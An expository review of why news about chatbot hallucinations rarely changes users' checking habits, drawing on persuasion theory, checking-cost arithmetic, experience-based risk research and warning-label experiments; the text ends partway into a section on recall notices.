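# Why publicized AI failures often fail to change user behaviour

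## What it means for publicity to change practice

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes produce plausible but false statements, including invented court cases, invented quotations and incorrect tax allowances. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. News organisations, courts and chatbot makers have publicised the problem for years, and many users know about it, but some of them still pass on answers they have not checked.

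A lawyer in a New York case, *Mata v. Avianca*, had just admitted to citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented when Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote about the case in May 2023. Willison expected the publicity to work better than a warning. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) noted that the ChatGPT page already had a footer about inaccurate information, and that users ignore footers. People respond to stories, Willison wrote, and this one would spread and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. The story did spread, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) quoted the prediction and called it naive, since a database of court decisions on hallucinated material had by then reached 116 entries.

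Hallucination comes from the way developers train and grade language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that learns patterns in text will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It also argues that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. Models write these guesses as fluently as they write facts, so readers have little to help them tell the two apart.

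### From a news story to a changed habit

Willison's prediction left out the steps between hearing a story and behaving differently. A user has to hear about the failure, believe that it applies to their own use, remember it when reading an answer, check the answer, find the error, and act on it.

Models of persuasion have long described change as a series of steps. The psychologist William McGuire counted twelve between a message and a settled change in behaviour, including storing the message in memory and retrieving it later. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, a summary of McGuire's work, compares a campaign to a chain because each step depends on all the earlier ones. If four in five of the users who reached each of the six steps above completed it, only about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power) would complete all six.

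A question about savings shows where publicity can fail to change what people do. Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account with a yearly deposit limit of £20,000. ChatGPT gave confident advice and did not correct the figure. A saver could ask the same question without knowing the limit.

A user may never have heard that chatbots make things up, and may not learn it from using one. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that 17% of people who look up facts with AI said they had never noticed it being wrong.

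Or she has heard about the failure but thinks of it as news about lawyers. Her question doesn't involve court cases, and she may assume that a chatbot takes tax rules from official pages. In a September 2025 Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults, a third of respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. People often know about other dangers, too, without connecting them to themselves. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) describes a 1986 survey about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses and causes lung cancer. All the respondents in a high-risk region knew what radon was, but half had never thought about testing their own homes.

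Even if she thinks the news applies to her, she read it in the autumn, and she asks her question in the last days of the tax year, when she is thinking about which funds to buy. According to earlier research, people in the middle of a task seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) applies that research to chatbots.

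A user who remembers a publicized failure may still not check the AI's output, because checking takes some of the time she hoped to save. The survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people called checking important but did not do it consistently.

If she does check, she can easily check the wrong thing. She will probably look up what the chatbot told her, such as the fees on a fund, and all of that may be correct even though the figure in her own question was wrong. She might also ask the chatbot whether it is sure. The lawyer in the Avianca case did this, and ChatGPT replied that the cases existed.

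Last, she may see the £20,000 limit on the tax authority's website and go ahead anyway, because she has already set up the transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

People don't always follow these steps in order. A careful saver looks up the limit without having read anything about AI, and an employer can make the check compulsory. But the steps help identify what publicity is likely to change. Weinstein and colleagues propose a model with seven stages, from never having heard of a hazard to keeping up a precaution over time. They think the media matter a good deal in making people aware of a hazard and getting them to think about it, but much less after that.

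A field experiment on radon in Columbus, Ohio, tested the later part of the path. Some of the 1,897 homeowners received a short video about high radon levels in local houses. Others received a video on how to test, with an order form for a test kit. A further group got both, and a control group got neither. Weinstein and colleagues report the percentages who ordered a test:

| Before the videos | Neither video | Risk video | How-to video and order form | Both |
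| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undecided about testing | 5.1 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
| Had decided to test | 8.0 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 35.8 |

The risk video changed minds but didn't produce tests. Among the undecided, 42% of those who saw it had moved at least one stage closer to testing by the follow-up interview, compared with 19% in the control group. A news story about hallucination has much in common with the risk video, and a researcher who asked only about attitudes would call such a story a success even if users checked no more answers than before. If anything, publicity is less likely to change what chatbot users do, because they have to decide whether to check every answer, while a homeowner orders a radon test only once.

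### Scepticism, checking and reliance

People use "trusting AI" to mean several things that Blanchard and colleagues separate. Scepticism means recognizing that a given answer may be wrong and may need checking. Checking, which they and many others call verification, means comparing the answer with another source before using it. They recommend that researchers record separately whether a user tried to check the answer and whether the check found the error. Reliance means letting the answer determine what one decides or submits.

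Most people use a chatbot to rely on it for something, so reliance is not a fault in itself. The fault is overreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice. Rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

Any of these can occur without the others. The saver can doubt the answer and use it anyway because the deadline is tonight. She can discard it without finding an error, simply because chatbots invent things. She can also check it out of habit, with no particular doubt. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* recounts that *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and public discourse, contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed. Its author, who acknowledged this in May 2026, can hardly have been ignorant of the subject.

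The little direct evidence available suggests that users' attitudes poorly predict whether they check answers. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users, seven in ten of them students, how far they trusted the answers and whether they double-checked before acting. The correlation was .01 (95% confidence interval −.15 to .17). It became −.12 when Pyae excluded five people who had ticked the same response throughout, so distrustful users may well check slightly more, but a strong tendency looks unlikely, at least in this group. The survey used a single question for each attitude or habit, and people who say they double-check may not do it.

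People can also rely heavily on AI that they don't trust much. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought aloud while they judged answers from AI systems and human experts. They cited hallucinations and weak mathematics as reasons for trusting AI little, but still relied on it heavily. According to the study, social factors drew them to the AI more than judgements of competence did. If so, another report of a hallucination would confirm what these students already believed without changing their habits.

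Even a direct measure of reliance can mislead. Suppose two users each receive 100 answers, 80 of them right, and each accept 80. The first accepts exactly the 80 right ones. The second chooses 80 at random, accepting about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones and rejecting about 16 right ones. Their rates of reliance are identical, so the second user's overreliance shows up only when right and wrong answers are counted separately. Trust questionnaires are also insufficient. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgement. When overreliance falls after a warning, users may be checking answers better or rejecting AI answers indiscriminately. Researchers can seldom tell which, because all 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine checking and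 two examine scepticism.

### What users might do differently

People who hear about an AI failure might stop using the tool, use it only for some tasks, check its answers more, or change nothing.

Some people may have quit using chatbots in response, but far more have started. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though the question's wording changed slightly. Users vary widely in how often they check chatbots' answers. In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always check, 51% selectively, and 11% never.

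A person who stops using a tool that is usually right loses its right answers along with its wrong ones, so these responses shouldn't be ranked by caution, with quitting at the top. Pyae cites earlier experiments in which people stopped following an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even though it outperformed the human alternative. People who stay away also lose more as the tools improve. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. The test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the model probably does better on everyday questions. Someone who gave up chatbots in 2023 avoided many errors that year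 but now goes without a much better tool, although people who use it without ever checking its answers will still submit mistakes.

How much checking makes sense depends on the stakes. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, an unnoticed error costs £300, and a check always finds it. A check is then worth up to £30 of the user's time. If the error would cost only £2, the check is worth up to 20 pence, and a user who has read every warning and carries on as before is behaving sensibly. So a survey or trial that finds no change doesn't necessarily show that publicity failed.

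The two opposite errors need not be equally bad. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that health care should guard against overreliance first, because a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. That seems right for medicine, but it applies less well to work where a slow or missing answer also does harm.

### What each kind of evidence can show

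Theories of how people respond to risk suggest where users will stop on the way from news to practice, but these predictions need testing. Randomised trials of warnings and training provide the strongest evidence because people are assigned to receive the message at random, so a later difference between the groups can be attributed to it. Weinstein and colleagues rate experiments well above questionnaires that compare people at a single moment. However, laboratory trials usually set the task right after the warning, so they barely test whether people would remember it months later.

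Medicine and road safety offer natural experiments. Researchers compare prescriptions or driving before and after an alert or scandal whose date is known. These studies capture the real-life behaviour of very large numbers of people. But other things may have changed at the same time, and a doctor who switches to another drug faces a different choice from a saver using a chatbot.

Public records of AI errors concern real work with real penalties, but they include only the errors that somebody caught. They can't be used to calculate an error rate without knowing how many people used AI and got it right. Courts are also unusual because, according to Scientific American, open proceedings and the threat of sanctions make lawyers' errors comparatively easy to track. Surveys cover private use and people who quit, but they rely on what respondents report about themselves. Where a company changed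 the product itself, researchers can check whether the failure became rarer or less harmful even though users behaved as before, and compare that result with the effect of publicity.

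## Theories of why people ignore a danger they know about

Economists, psychologists and security researchers have tried to explain why people don't change their behaviour after learning of a danger. Some explain it as a sensible use of time, and others as a mistake that may come from misleading experience, overconfidence about one's own risk, or failure to act on one's intentions. These explanations have different implications for what publicity can achieve. Researchers developed nearly all of them before chatbots existed, so how well each one applies to chatbot users is an open question.

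### When a check is worth its cost

A user gains by checking an answer when

p × d × L > c

p is her estimate of how often such answers are wrong, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is her loss from a missed error, and c is the burden of checking, mostly the time it takes. The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument. Looking up a case costs her $50 of working time, and a bad citation that reaches the judge costs her $5,000 in fines and lost fees. When she looks up a bad citation, she catches the problem nine times in ten. She may miss it if the case exists but doesn't support her point. If p is the probability that a citation is bad, checking pays when p × 0.9 × $5,000 exceeds $50, so p has to be above 1/90, or about 1.1%.

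This threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. A sloppier check that costs the same but catches only three in ten bad citations is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 3.3%. For an internal memo in which a mistake would cost $200, even the careful check is worthwhile only above 28%. Users who check only some answers may be roughly following this rule.

Publicity mostly changes p, the user's estimate of how likely an error is. A story about invented cases might raise the lawyer's estimate from 0.5% to 3%, and she would start to check. It would not change the behaviour of a colleague whose estimate rises from 3% to 10%, because he was already checking, or of one whose estimate rises from 0.01% to 0.5%, because he still has no reason to check. News of errors should therefore have the most effect on people just below their threshold for checking, and very little on low-stakes use.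 News of fines instead raises L, the loss from an error, and an article that explains a quick way to look up a case lowers c, the effort of checking. The theory would be wrong about people who think an error is likely and serious, know of a quick check, and still don't make it.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that it is usually reasonable for users to ignore security advice about passwords, web addresses and browser warnings. Phishing, in which a fraudster's website imitates a real one, caught about 0.37% of users a year according to the estimates he used. If each victim spends ten hours sorting out the damage, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year. Reading web addresses carefully for one minute a day would take the same user 365 minutes a year. He put direct US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents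 for each adult online.

Herley's test for advice has the same form as the formula above, in that the effort of following it has to be smaller than the harm it prevents, averaged over everyone who receives it. He argues that people who give advice tend to describe the worst case, while users care about the average one. He also thinks that users can make only a limited effort. One US government site offered 51 security tips, each leading to at least a page of text. A user at her limit can take up a new precaution only by dropping an old one. On this view, a news story about chatbot errors competes with everything else she has been told to be careful about.

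The argument only partly applies to chatbots. At a rate of 0.37% a year, the average user would fall for a phishing site once in 270 years, whereas the best model in Artificial Analysis' test of difficult factual questions gets about 12% wrong. At that error rate, the lawyer's check, which costs $50, is worth making whenever a missed error would cost more than about $460. Skipping the check is therefore reasonable for a question about a film's release date but not for a court filing.

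Showing that security advice isn't worth the effort doesn't show that users ignore it for that reason. Herley infers the reason from the fact that they rejected the advice. But few users know how often phishing succeeds, and someone who ignores all advice out of laziness will look rational wherever the danger is small. Laziness and rational neglect predict different behaviour where a precaution is easy and the danger is large. Herley expects people to adopt good advice in those cases, so if they don't, rational neglect can't be the reason.

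### Costs that fall on other people

The lawyer in the example counts only her own $5,000 loss. Suppose the court and the opposing side together lose another $5,000 searching for a case that doesn't exist. Counting everyone's losses, a $50 check is worthwhile if the error rate is above about 0.6%, half the lawyer's own threshold. If she believes the rate is 0.8%, the check is worth $36 to her and $72 to everyone together, so she skips it even though its total benefit exceeds its cost.

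The difference can be far larger in medicine. Suppose a wrong dose costs a doctor $5,000 in time and complaints, and does the patient harm valued at $200,000. The doctor's private threshold is again 1.1%, but the threshold that includes the patient's harm is about 0.03%, or one wrong answer in 3,700. Most doctors care about their patients, so their real threshold is probably between the two.

Online banking customers also had little to gain from precautions that mainly protected the bank. US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reported it within two days, and Herley quotes large banks that promised to refund the whole loss.

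If people act on what they personally stand to lose, stories about harm to courts or patients should change behaviour less than stories about penalties for whoever submitted the error. A trial could test this by giving each kind of story to a different group of professionals. If both groups then checked AI output equally often, either they already cared about other people's losses or they weren't weighing losses at all.

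### What a run of good answers teaches

The formula depends on what the user believes the error rate is. She may have read the rate or estimated it from the answers she has received. Psychologists call a choice based on reported rates a decision from description and one based on past outcomes a decision from experience. People treat rare events differently in the two.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one to play for real money. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble,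 compared with 72% of those who sampled the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Each difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

Small samples are part of the reason. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. The students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The outcomes from the second half of a student's button presses correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

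Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error accounts for the effect, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, maintain that it persists beyond sampling error. Publishing an accurate error rate would give a chatbot user who has seen too few answers the information she lacks, but it may not help much if she would underweight rare errors even after seeing a representative sample.

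Most users have read that chatbots invent things and have also received many good answers from them. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) studied this combination in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*. Their participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, but each press carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Some participants read a warning about this loss before they started. Others read it after 50 presses, with a note that the risk had been there from the beginning.

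From the 51st press on, everyone had the same warning, but the two groups behaved differently. In the second experiment, the screen displayed the results of both buttons after every press, so both groups saw the same outcomes. Participants warned early chose the risky button in 53% of the last 50 presses, and those warned late chose it in 80%. The third experiment postponed any loss to the end of the session, so that nobody could experience one before then, and the corresponding figures were 46% and 71%.

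The risky button paid about 11.5 cents a press on average, so the late group wasn't being reckless in choosing it. But in a further experiment, 50 people who read full descriptions of both buttons and planned all 100 rounds in advance chose the risky one only about a quarter of the time. Repeatedly pressing the risky button without harm seems to have moved people away from what they would otherwise have preferred.

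In the fourth experiment, however, participants first watched 50 outcomes from each button without choosing between them, and the timing of the warning made no significant difference. Even those who had read it at the start chose the risky button 77% of the time. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning has an advantage over a later one only if people are making decisions when they receive it. These participants resemble someone who read in 2023 that AI had invented court cases, then watched colleagues get good answers for two years before starting to use a chatbot. That person may have gained nothing from hearing the news early.

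If safe experience makes people respond less to warnings, publicity should change the habits of beginners more than those of long-standing users. Barron and colleagues mention the stomach drug cisapride, which received the strongest type of US warning in 1995. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. The researchers treat such cases as suggestive, because people who keep taking a drug tend to be those it suits. A better test would compare how new and experienced chatbot users who do the same work respond to a new report of errors. If both groups increased their checking by the same amount, safe experience would not be the obstacle.

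A good run can mislead even a user who weighs her evidence evenly. Suppose the lawyer estimates the error rate by Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: take the number of errors seen plus one, and divide it by the number of answers plus two. After n answers with no visible error the estimate is

1 / (n + 2)

Her estimate starts at one half, which is very cautious. It falls to 10% after 8 good answers and reaches her threshold of 1/90 after 88. The 89th good answer lowers it to 1/91, just under 1.1%, so she stops checking.

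Now suppose the true error rate is 2%. Each check is worth $90 to her and costs $50, so stopping is a mistake. If she notices every error, the chance that 89 answers in a row look clean is 0.98 to the 89th power, or about 17%. If she notices only one error in five, she sees an error in only 0.4% of answers, and the chance rises to about 70%.

In the first case, more experience would correct her, because an error would eventually appear and raise her estimate. In the second case, more experience makes matters worse. Her estimate settles near 0.4%, which makes a check look worth $18, and every further answer makes her more certain. People who stop checking also notice fewer errors, so the first case tends to turn into the second. Of the people who use AI to find facts, 17% told YouGov that they had never noticed a mistake, and many of them may be in this position. As models improve, users go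 longer without seeing an error, and more of the confidence they gain from this is justified.

By the same arithmetic, if a news story counts for as much as one wrong answer she found herself, the lawyer needs 178 clean answers instead of 89 before she stops checking. At ten answers a day, the story adds about nine days of checking. A measured error rate should keep her checking longer. If she starts from a test that found 20 errors in 1,000 answers of the kind she needs, 89 clean answers lower her estimate only to 1.9%, and she keeps checking. This assumes that she gives the test's answers as much weight as those she checked herself, which the experiments with buttons make doubtful.

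### Believing that it happens to other people

People can accept a published error rate and still think it doesn't apply to them. Neil Weinstein described this tendency in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). In the first of two studies, 258 college students estimated how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. Overall, they rated themselves more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

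A lawyer with optimistic bias thinks her own risk is lower than that of lawyers in general. She may think that she writes better prompts, or that she would spot a fake citation. A story about another lawyer's fabricated citations raises her estimate of the risk to lawyers in general but barely changes her estimate of her own. If this bias is at work, publicity should change what people believe about the tool more than what they believe about their own work. Stories about someone in the reader's own job, doing the same task, should also work better than stories about strangers.

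A second paper called *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), subtitled "A cautionary note", shows that with the usual way of measuring the bias, unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. Suppose that five of 100 chatbot users pass on a false statement in half of their documents, while the other 95 do so in one document in a hundred. The average is about 3.5%, so those 95 are right to call their own risk below average.

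Researchers could avoid this problem with chatbots by planting errors in a set of answers, asking each user how many she expects to catch, and counting how many she does catch. If the forecasts were accurate, the users' optimism would be well founded. If a news story raised people's estimates of their own risk as much as their estimates of everyone else's, optimism could not explain why they fail to act on the story.

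### A danger and something to do about it

A story can also fail because it frightens people without giving them anything useful to do. According to protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, a warning works when people see both a real threat and an effective response they can carry out. The communication researcher Kim Witte built on this theory in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), which introduced the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages have no effect and others backfire.

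*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes a model in which people appraise a warning in two steps. They first judge how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there and don't change their behaviour. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they are capable of it (self-efficacy). People who believe both try to control the danger. People who doubt either try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever warned them. Once the threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it, a scarier message makes people less likely to protect themselves.

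These terms match the checking formula fairly closely. Likelihood is p, severity is L, response efficacy is d, and high self-efficacy resembles a low c. Under the formula, a frightening report that offers no good check does not change behaviour, but according to Witte it can make people less willing to protect themselves than before.

Witte uses radon as an example of a warning that failed at the first step. Tests were simple and cheap, but most people did not respond because they thought their homes had less radon than average and underestimated the danger. Most chatbot users probably stop at the same step, since a wrong answer about a recipe is rarely frightening. Professionals who could lose money or a licence are more likely to reach the second step, and their response should then depend on the task. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a case exists, but she has no equally quick way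 to find out whether a chatbot's summary of 300 pages has left out the one page that matters. The same publicity should therefore lead her to check citations more than summaries.

The experimental evidence supports part of the theory. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons, with 19,736 participants, between a frightening message and a milder message or none. The frightening messages had more effect on intentions and behaviour when they included information that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were able to do it made no difference, although the main theories treat both kinds of information as necessary. Messages that cast doubt on the recommended action did no worse than others, which fits poorly with Witte's prediction that their readers would turn to denial. Because the analysis pools what people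 intended with what they did, it is weaker evidence about behaviour than its size suggests.

Protection motivation theory and Witte's model both predict that an article about an AI failure will change behaviour more if it names a check and shows it catching the error than if it only reports the damage. If a trial found no difference between the two kinds of article, both theories would lose much of their support. In the Ohio radon experiment, a how-to video and order form led to far more tests than a video about the danger, which is consistent with both theories. However, the order form also made testing easier, which would explain the result as well.

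### Good intentions and useful tools

People who accept a warning about AI and intend to check its answers may still not do so. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, analysed 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention but only about 64% on behaviour.

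Surveys suggest a stronger link between intentions and behaviour than experiments do. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of .53, which accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour. But, as *The Intention-Behavior Gap* notes, a correlation doesn't show how much changing people's intentions will change their behaviour. Experiments do show this, though the ratio of behaviour change to intention change may not be stable, since McDermott contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau.

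Suppose that a wave of news about hallucination raised users' intention to check by 0.2 standard deviations. If their behaviour changed about half as much, checking would rise by 0.1 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, so a study of a hundred users would most likely find no effect even if publicity had a small one. The theory also implies that publicity will change questionnaire answers more than recorded behaviour, since there would be no gap to explain if both changed equally.

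In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model to explain whether people use a tool at all. Davis argued that people take up software if they believe it will improve their work and be easy to use, and he found that usefulness was more closely related to use than ease was. A report about an invented citation should therefore reduce use only as far as it makes the tool seem less useful. A lawyer who drafts letters twice as fast with a chatbot has little reason to consider it less useful after reading such a report.

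Davis's model can explain how a tool gains users while its reputation for accuracy is poor, as happened with chatbots in the United States, although better chatbots and wider availability would also explain this growth. The model would be less plausible if people gave up a tool after bad publicity while still rating it as useful and easy to use as before. Davis wrote about adopting software, not checking its output, but the idea can be extended to checking. A check takes time and effort, and it seems useless on most days because most checks find nothing.

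Finally, knowing about an error may not stop it from looking right. In *Knowing is Half the Battle*, Santos and Gendler (2014) described the "G.I. Joe fallacy", the mistaken belief that knowing about a bias does much to help people resist it. They named it after a 1980s American cartoon that ended with a moral and the line in their title. A shopper who knows that $19.99 is almost $20 still feels that she is getting a better deal. In their view, habits, emotions and choice of situation influence what people do far more than conscious knowledge does. A fluent paragraph about a court case that never took place may likewise seem true to a reader who knows that AI can invent cases. If so, publicity will teach people what a hallucination is without making them better at noticing one.

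Santos and Gendler's short polemical essay goes too far if taken in its strongest sense. Sellier et al. (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, tested a single session of game-based training that had reduced biases in the laboratory, and found that the benefit carried over to decisions in the field. But a training game involves much more than a news story does, so the result doesn't show whether information alone would have worked.

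The fallacy also matters more when people rely on scepticism than when they rely on checking. People can't decide to stop feeling that $19.99 is cheap, but a lawyer can look up every citation whether or not it seems suspicious. Publicity that leads a law firm to require this check could therefore succeed where an appeal to stay alert fails. To test Santos and Gendler's claim, researchers could show participants a mix of true and false chatbot answers, tell half the participants about hallucination beforehand, and let nobody look anything up. The claim would be wrong if the informed half rejected more of the false answers without also rejecting more of the true ones.

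## Trials of warning labels on products and in web browsers

Safety researchers were testing whether warnings change behaviour decades before chatbots existed. They put labels on drain cleaner, filing cabinets and cigarette packs and recorded what people did. Browser makers later counted users' responses to millions of security warnings. Labels have an advantage over publicity because people see them while using the product, whereas they may have read a news story months earlier.

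### The stages between a label and an action

The standard model in this field is the communication–human information processing model (C-HIP), which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A source sends a warning through a channel, such as a label or a siren, and the recipient processes it in stages. *Preface to the Special Issue*, by Mayhorn and Wogalter, lists them in order: the recipient notices the warning, attends to it long enough to take in the message, understands and remembers it, believes it, feels motivated to act, and acts. A block at any stage can stop the process. McGuire's account of persuasion has a similar structure, but C-HIP also includes the surroundings, such as poor lighting or the behaviour of other people in the room.

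Designers can work on each stage separately. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, recommend large bold print, colour and borders to attract attention. For the later stages, they recommend stating the hazard, its consequences and how to avoid it explicitly. For example, a chemical label should mention severe lung injury and the type of mask to wear. They also advise placing a warning as close as possible to the hazard in time and space.

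*Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a research review for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes an experiment by Frantz and Rhoades on where to place warnings. People setting up an office had to load a filing cabinet, which can tip over if the top drawer is filled first. Nobody noticed the warning when it was on the shipping carton, but nearly everyone did when it was on a cardboard strip across the top drawer.

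Getting people to notice a label is only the start, as three experiments show. The review describes the first, which Friedmann ran in 1988 with household chemicals. Young, Frantz and colleagues (2002), in *Safety Signs & Labels*, describe the other two, both with filing cabinets. The figures are percentages of participants:

| Product and label | Noticed the label | Said they read at least some of it | Obeyed |
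| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drain opener and wood cleaner | 88 | 46 | 27 |
| Filing cabinet, plain label | 93 | 67 | 53 at most |
| Filing cabinet, label in the US standard format | 98 | 57 | 17 at most |

Even the figures in the last column overstate the labels' effect. In the third experiment, 14 of the 84 participants loaded the bottom drawer first, as the label instructed, but ten of them had not read any of it. Only four people, about 5%, both read some of the label and did what it said. Researchers can learn little about a warning from the number of people who behave safely unless they also know how many would have done so without it.

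People can also understand a warning and still ignore it. In 1994 Lawrence Zeitlin gave students safety instructions for an electric chain saw and then had them use it. Afterwards 87% could recall the instructions, but according to the CPSC overall compliance was 55%, and 41% among students who had used a chain saw before. Experienced and inexperienced students remembered the instructions about equally well. Zeitlin attributed the difference in compliance to experience and attitudes to risk, which fits Barron and colleagues' finding that a run of safe choices weakens a warning.

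People's statements about warnings are a poor guide to these losses. Smith-Jackson and Durak asked 37 people to mix powders and liquids that looked hazardous, with gloves and goggles on the table and a warning sign on the wall above. Afterwards, the participants rated how likely they would be to wear the equipment in response to the sign. The average was 88 out of 100 for a sign with an orange background and the word "WARNING", and 69 for plain text. Young and colleagues report that no participant had looked at either sign before starting work.

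### Gloves in the next room

Even a little extra effort can deter people from following a warning. For *Warning compliance*, an undergraduate thesis supervised by Wogalter, McKenna (1988) had people carry out a chemistry task with written instructions, which included a warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer people complied when doing so took more effort. In similar experiments published by Wogalter, Allison and McKenna in 1989, most participants put on the equipment when it lay on the laboratory table, but only a few did so when they had to fetch it from an adjacent room.

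Dingus, Hathaway and Hunn found an even sharper drop outside the laboratory. They watched 920 racquetball players on courts with a sign about eye injuries on the door and another sign on the wall inside. When a box of goggles stood just outside the door, 60% of players wore them. None did when they had to collect goggles from a desk 60 feet away, or when the site had no goggles. The researchers also gave people a cleaning product to use at home for a week, with a label recommending gloves. About 87% wore gloves if the researchers had supplied them, compared with 25% if not.

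Some players would probably take goggles from a free box even without a sign, so the warning can't account for all of the 60%. The players who didn't walk to get goggles weren't necessarily careless. A player who values a minute at 30 cents and avoiding an eye injury at $30,000 has good reason to skip the walk if the chance of an injury in one game is below 1 in 100,000. If the groups were alike, almost none of the players who took goggles from the box would have walked 60 feet for them.

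Other people's behaviour also affects compliance. McKenna found that the presence of one person who complied could raise compliance, and the presence of one who didn't could lower it, whether the equipment was near or far. The 1989 paper includes a field study in a women's dormitory, where a sign warned that the elevator might stick between floors. Most residents ignored the sign when they were alone or when a researcher's accomplice took the elevator. When the accomplice took the stairs, 16 of 18 residents did too. A lawyer whose colleagues look up every citation may therefore do the same without thinking about hallucination.

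### What happens across many trials

Single experiments can give exaggerated results, so researchers have pooled them. Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997), in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, concluded that warnings do increase safe behaviour on average. Argo and Main (2004), in *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels*, analysed attention, reading and comprehension, recall, judgement and behaviour separately. Vivid design, the label's position and familiarity with the product influenced whether people noticed a warning. The features they examined made little difference to reading, recall or judgement. Behaviour depended on how burdensome it was to comply. A design that gets more people to notice a label therefore may not get more of them to obey it.

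Young and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the American standard format for safety labels, which adds a signal word, a colour and often a symbol to the text. In one study of 420 racquetball players, 10% wore goggles after seeing either a plain sign or one in the standard format. Sun visors in Ford Escorts carried a reminder to fasten the lap belt, and its design came closer to the standard with each revision. Among occupants in crashes, lap-belt use was 58% for the 1991 cars, 60% for 1992, 65% for 1993 and 58% for 1994, with no statistically reliable difference. None of the studies they reviewed was designed specifically to test the standard. But wherever the labels also differed in content, the standard one arguably had the stronger wording, which should have helped it.

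A plain sign did change behaviour in a trial by Shaver and Braun, who put up a scaffold in front of three adjacent doors and watched 4,620 people approach. The sign warned of overhead construction and asked people to use the centre door, the safe one, which was a step or two away. It significantly increased the share who avoided the hazard, and adding colours and symbols had no further effect.

### Recall notices

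Product recalls resemble news about AI errors more closely than warning labels do. A recall notice reaches people who already own the product, usually while they are doing something else, and they have to find out whether the problem affects them.

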